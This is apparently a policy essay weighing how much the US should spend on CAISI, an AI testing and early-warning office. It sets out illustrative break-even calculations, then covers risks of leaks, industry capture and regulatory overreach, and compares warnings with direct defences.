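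In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

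One percent of an economy of about $30 trillion is $300 billion a year, more than 3,500 times IFP's budget for CAISI. But these results depend on how effectively the money reduces the risk, and Jones's model does not show that a testing office would be effective. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school he could not say exactly what the right number was.

An argument for almost unlimited spending also gives Congress little help in choosing between proposals. It supports a CAISI budget of either $84 million or $840 million, along with spending on vaccines, secure data centres and better locks on laboratory doors. Winter and Bullock can reply that governments spend far too little on all of these, which may be true, but lawmakers still have to decide what to fund first.

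### What would the system have to achieve?

The sums in this part are illustrations, not estimates. The simplest one asks how much the system would have to reduce the yearly probability of a disaster to cover its cost:

Break-even cut in annual probability = annual cost ÷ size of the loss

| Loss | Break-even cut at $84 million a year | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.4 percentage points | About 1 in 12 |
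| $10 billion | 0.84 points | About 1 in 120 |
| $100 billion | 0.084 points | About 1 in 1,200 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0084 points | About 1 in 12,000 |

The smallest loss in the table, $1 billion, is the level above which California's SB 53 treats damage as catastrophic. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, uses the same figure to define a major terrorist attack involving AI. The largest loss, $1 trillion, is close to Jones's figure for Covid-19, which was 4% of the American economy, or about $850 billion in 2020.

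If a disaster causing a $1 billion loss had a 10% chance of happening each year, the system would have to cut that chance to 1.6% to justify its cost. For a $1 trillion loss with a yearly chance of 1%, it would only have to cut the chance to 0.9916%. Nobody could measure whether such a small reduction had happened, though it looks easy to achieve.

It is also misleading to think of the budget as buying a cut in probability directly. Money for CAISI reduces harm only if several things go right in turn:

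| Step | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| A $1 trillion loss would otherwise occur in a given year | 1% |
| Testers detect the capability behind it | 0.5 |
| The alert reaches the right people in time | 0.5 |
| They act on it | 0.3 |
| Share of the harm that their action averts | 0.2 |

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly benefit:

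0.01 × $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = $150 million

The system would prevent 1.5% of an expected loss of $10 billion, a benefit of $150 million. That is $66 million more than the system costs, a respectable return but far less than a thousandfold one. Halving any one of the figures used to calculate the benefit would reduce it to $75 million, less than the cost.

By the same calculation, the system looks like poor value against smaller disasters. Even if a $1 billion loss were certain every year, preventing 1.5% of it would save only $15 million. The financial case therefore depends on very large losses being realistic, or on the system's everyday uses being worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

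| Change to the example | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $150 million |
| Yearly probability of 0.1% instead of 1% | $15 million |
| Companies would have given an equally good warning in 60% of cases | $60 million |
| A sudden jump in ability halves detection, timely alerts and action together | About $19 million |
| Perfect detection | $300 million |
| Officials act on every timely alert and avert all the harm | $2.5 billion |

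Neither detection nor response can be perfect, but the last two rows suggest that improving the response would help much more than improving the tests. A larger CAISI budget would mostly pay for testing, analysis and advice, and would not cover the utilities' engineers or a vaccine.

All these inputs are guesses. AI has never caused a trillion-dollar loss, so there is no record from which to estimate the yearly probability of one. Casper expects credible risks within months or a year or two, if they aren't here already, but says it is hard to predict when a particular event will happen. Testers don't know how often they miss a real danger. The figure for action is a judgement about how officials would respond in a situation none of them has faced, and the share of harm averted would be very different for a software flaw and an epidemic. Someone who in good faith chose figures three times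 lower or higher at two steps would get a result anywhere from about $17 million to $1.35 billion.

The same calculation applies if the office accidentally increases the risk. Raising the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.0066 percentage points would add enough expected harm to cancel the office's entire $66 million surplus. This is the main weakness in the claim that almost any improvement in the odds is worth its cost, because an equally small increase in risk would do as much harm as the improvement does good. Winter and Bullock accept that governments should be wary of counterproductive measures. Whether the office does more good than harm matters far more than whether it costs $50 million or $100 million, but nobody could observe a change of 0.0066 percentage points in either direction, so people have to judge the office by how it works.

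### How a better-funded watcher could do harm

The office's silence could make people less safe. The pump firm might postpone an update because the government had raised no alarm, when the testers had missed the flaw or never looked for it. CAISI's silence in 2026 was especially hard to interpret because, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

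The office could reduce this danger by never declaring a model safe and instead publishing what its staff tested, how hard they tried and what they left out. A utility would then know, for example, that nobody had tested the model against pump controls. More money would help testers cover more dangers, but this remedy works only if officials let the office publish, which funding cannot guarantee.

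People may also fail to act on accurate warnings. Mehta lists this gap between finding a risk and acting on it as one of the two problems an early warning system should solve. In the example above, the system covers its cost as long as people act on more than about 17% of timely alerts. That is easy to achieve for software flaws, because the firm that makes the pump program can repair it without waiting for a minister, but harder when only a government can deal with the danger, particularly if acting would hurt an industry it wants to promote.

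John Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests a "response ladder" that links each level of severity to an action chosen in advance. Bailey also wants clear rules on who decides, on what evidence, with how much notice and with what right of appeal. These rules would cost very little compared with testing. Without these rules, Congress would get poor value from a larger CAISI.

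A warning office also collects information that other people want to steal. Criminals could learn from a leaked report which model is good at attacking water pumps, or a rival could learn how far along a company's next product is. Winter and Bullock argue that waiting would make this risk worse, because an agency that first handled such secrets during a crisis would have no practice protecting them. They point to the reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, under which about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. When the bureau asked for comments, AI companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes and stressed the need to handle the information securely.

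IFP plays down the risk to trade secrets, except for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Leaks of dangerous knowledge are a more serious problem. A firm can fix a software flaw after it leaks, but nobody can take back a leaked method for making a biological virus more dangerous. Specialists could examine such details on the developer's premises, as with models' parameters, so that the office wouldn't have to store them. Some risk of a leak would remain, and for biology it could outweigh the benefit of collecting the details.

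Large AI companies might gain too much influence over the office. They have the models, the computing power and most of the experts, and IFP would bring CAISI closer to them by placing CAISI staff inside the companies and signing contracts with them. Tests written with the biggest developers' help could favor their products or impose costs that smaller competitors can't afford. Mehta would limit the burden on small companies by basing requirements on a developer's capabilities and reach. Under Mehta's proposal, company staff could join the groups that respond to reports but would have to withdraw from cases involving their own employer.

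A tiny budget doesn't protect the office from this influence either. If it can't afford its own engineers and computers, it has to borrow them from the companies, and it can hardly challenge a test result it can't repeat. Funding therefore makes independence possible, but it should not come with conditions set by developers.

### Would defences be a better use of the money?

Unlike warnings, general defences work even when nobody has foreseen the danger. A hospital that has updated its computers is harder to attack whether or not CAISI has detected a new hacking ability. On the illustrative figures, $84 million spent on defences would do more good than the warning system if it reduced the expected loss by more than 1.5%.

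It is not obvious that spending the money directly on defenses would do more good. Divided among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, it would give each about $1,700 a year. A warning can show which few hundred of them use the vulnerable pump program and should get help first. Sending an alert is also much cheaper than protecting every system against every attack. The comparison is less clear for biology, where stockpiles of masks and better ventilation would help against many diseases, including natural ones.

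Frazier gives a reason to worry about spending too much on warnings alone. Private owners hold between 50% and 85% of American critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and some run old systems that their makers no longer update. An alert is of little use to a utility that cannot install the fix. Casper describes risk management as making disasters both less frequent and "more endurable", and warning systems mainly help with the first.

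The value of early warning also depends on timing. Casper expects that an openly available model may match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026. Early warning can do little more for that ability, so extra money would probably do more good if spent on defences. But testing for abilities that no model has yet could still give people time to prepare. IFP recommends funding both testing and defences, with separate investments in cybersecurity and protection against biological threats. That is sensible, but IFP doesn't say what to cut if Congress won't pay for everything.

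### The money and the powers

Funding the office carries a different risk from giving it regulatory powers, and Congress can do either without the other. For example, it can pay for tests without letting the testers block a release.

| What the government adds | Main new risk | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Money for staff, tests and secure computers | Poor testing or a leak makes people less safe | Freedom to publish; strict limits on what the office stores |
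| Compulsory reports and access to models | Officials use what they learn to put pressure on companies | Limits on use; penalties for breaking them; outside oversight |
| Power to delay or block a release | Licensing by officials who favour some firms over others | Published thresholds; a right of appeal; an expiry date |

Surveillance and coercion belong mostly to the second and third rows. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects governments to take control of powerful AI, as they did with earlier military technologies. He thinks their control could become permanent, because a state that controlled the best AI systems and the chips could use both to monitor everyone else's AI development. He considers some state control inevitable and the risks that motivate it real. He proposes sharing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government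 and outside organisations.

Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously enough to leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But they think a government is quite unlikely to do harm by being very good at testing models. That is persuasive for a laboratory that measures hacking ability, but less so for a system that also tracks chip sales and has staff inside every leading developer, because that system's information would show a hostile official where each company is vulnerable.

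Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to oversee the agencies, but White House oversight offers no protection against pressure from the White House itself. According to a reader's comment on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If similar reasoning applied to an AI testing agency, Congress would find it harder to protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. Publication, reports to Congress and independent outside testers would then matter more.

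The fear that a warning office will grow into a licensing authority has some basis. Mehta presents a voluntary pilot that is "designed to mature into a statutory regime". Bullock describes the libertarian objection that a government given a new tool will find uses for it, and says he can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers. Frazier notes that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that AI models might need a process like the one for approving medicines.

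Yet the clearest case of licensing so far came from a government with very little capacity to test models, and CAISI's small budget of $10 million did not prevent it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June order against Anthropic created a licensing regime in practice by showing that the government would force a model off the market if it thought the model too dangerous. It accepts that such powers may be necessary, but objects that officials acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

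Bailey argues that weak capacity made the decision more arbitrary. Officials who can't measure risk can't tell a new danger from an old one that also appears in a more powerful product. Some of the weaker models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 had been public since October 2025. The centre could pay for itself by helping the government avoid one mistaken restriction a year, if that restriction would have cost customers and developers $84 million. But a minister who wants to punish a company may not care about the test results, so this benefit depends on officials being willing to change their minds.

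An evaluator can also gain power without any change in the law. In a statement quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, Anthropic named CAISI among the agencies it had worked with before Fable 5 returned. If developers expect a restricted model to stay restricted until CAISI is satisfied, passing CAISI's tests will work like getting a licence, whatever its official role. The centre could limit this by reporting only its findings and leaving a named official to decide on any restriction and explain the decision.

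Frazier argues that the president has no legal basis for requiring AI models to be vetted before release, and that Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a scheme. He would include in that law an expiry date, compulsory reviews and clear ways to end the scheme. These safeguards suit the power to block releases better than the funding for testing. The power should lapse unless lawmakers are persuaded to renew it, but a testing team that might close in two years would struggle to hire.

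Congress may combine the funding with weaker regulation. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans hope to pass a bill by Jay Obernolte and others before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as part of what the newspaper calls an attempt to lock in weak regulation. Winter and Bullock warn against overriding state AI laws before a federal replacement exists. If lawmakers attached such an override to the funding, CAISI could have ten times its present budget while developers had fewer reporting duties.
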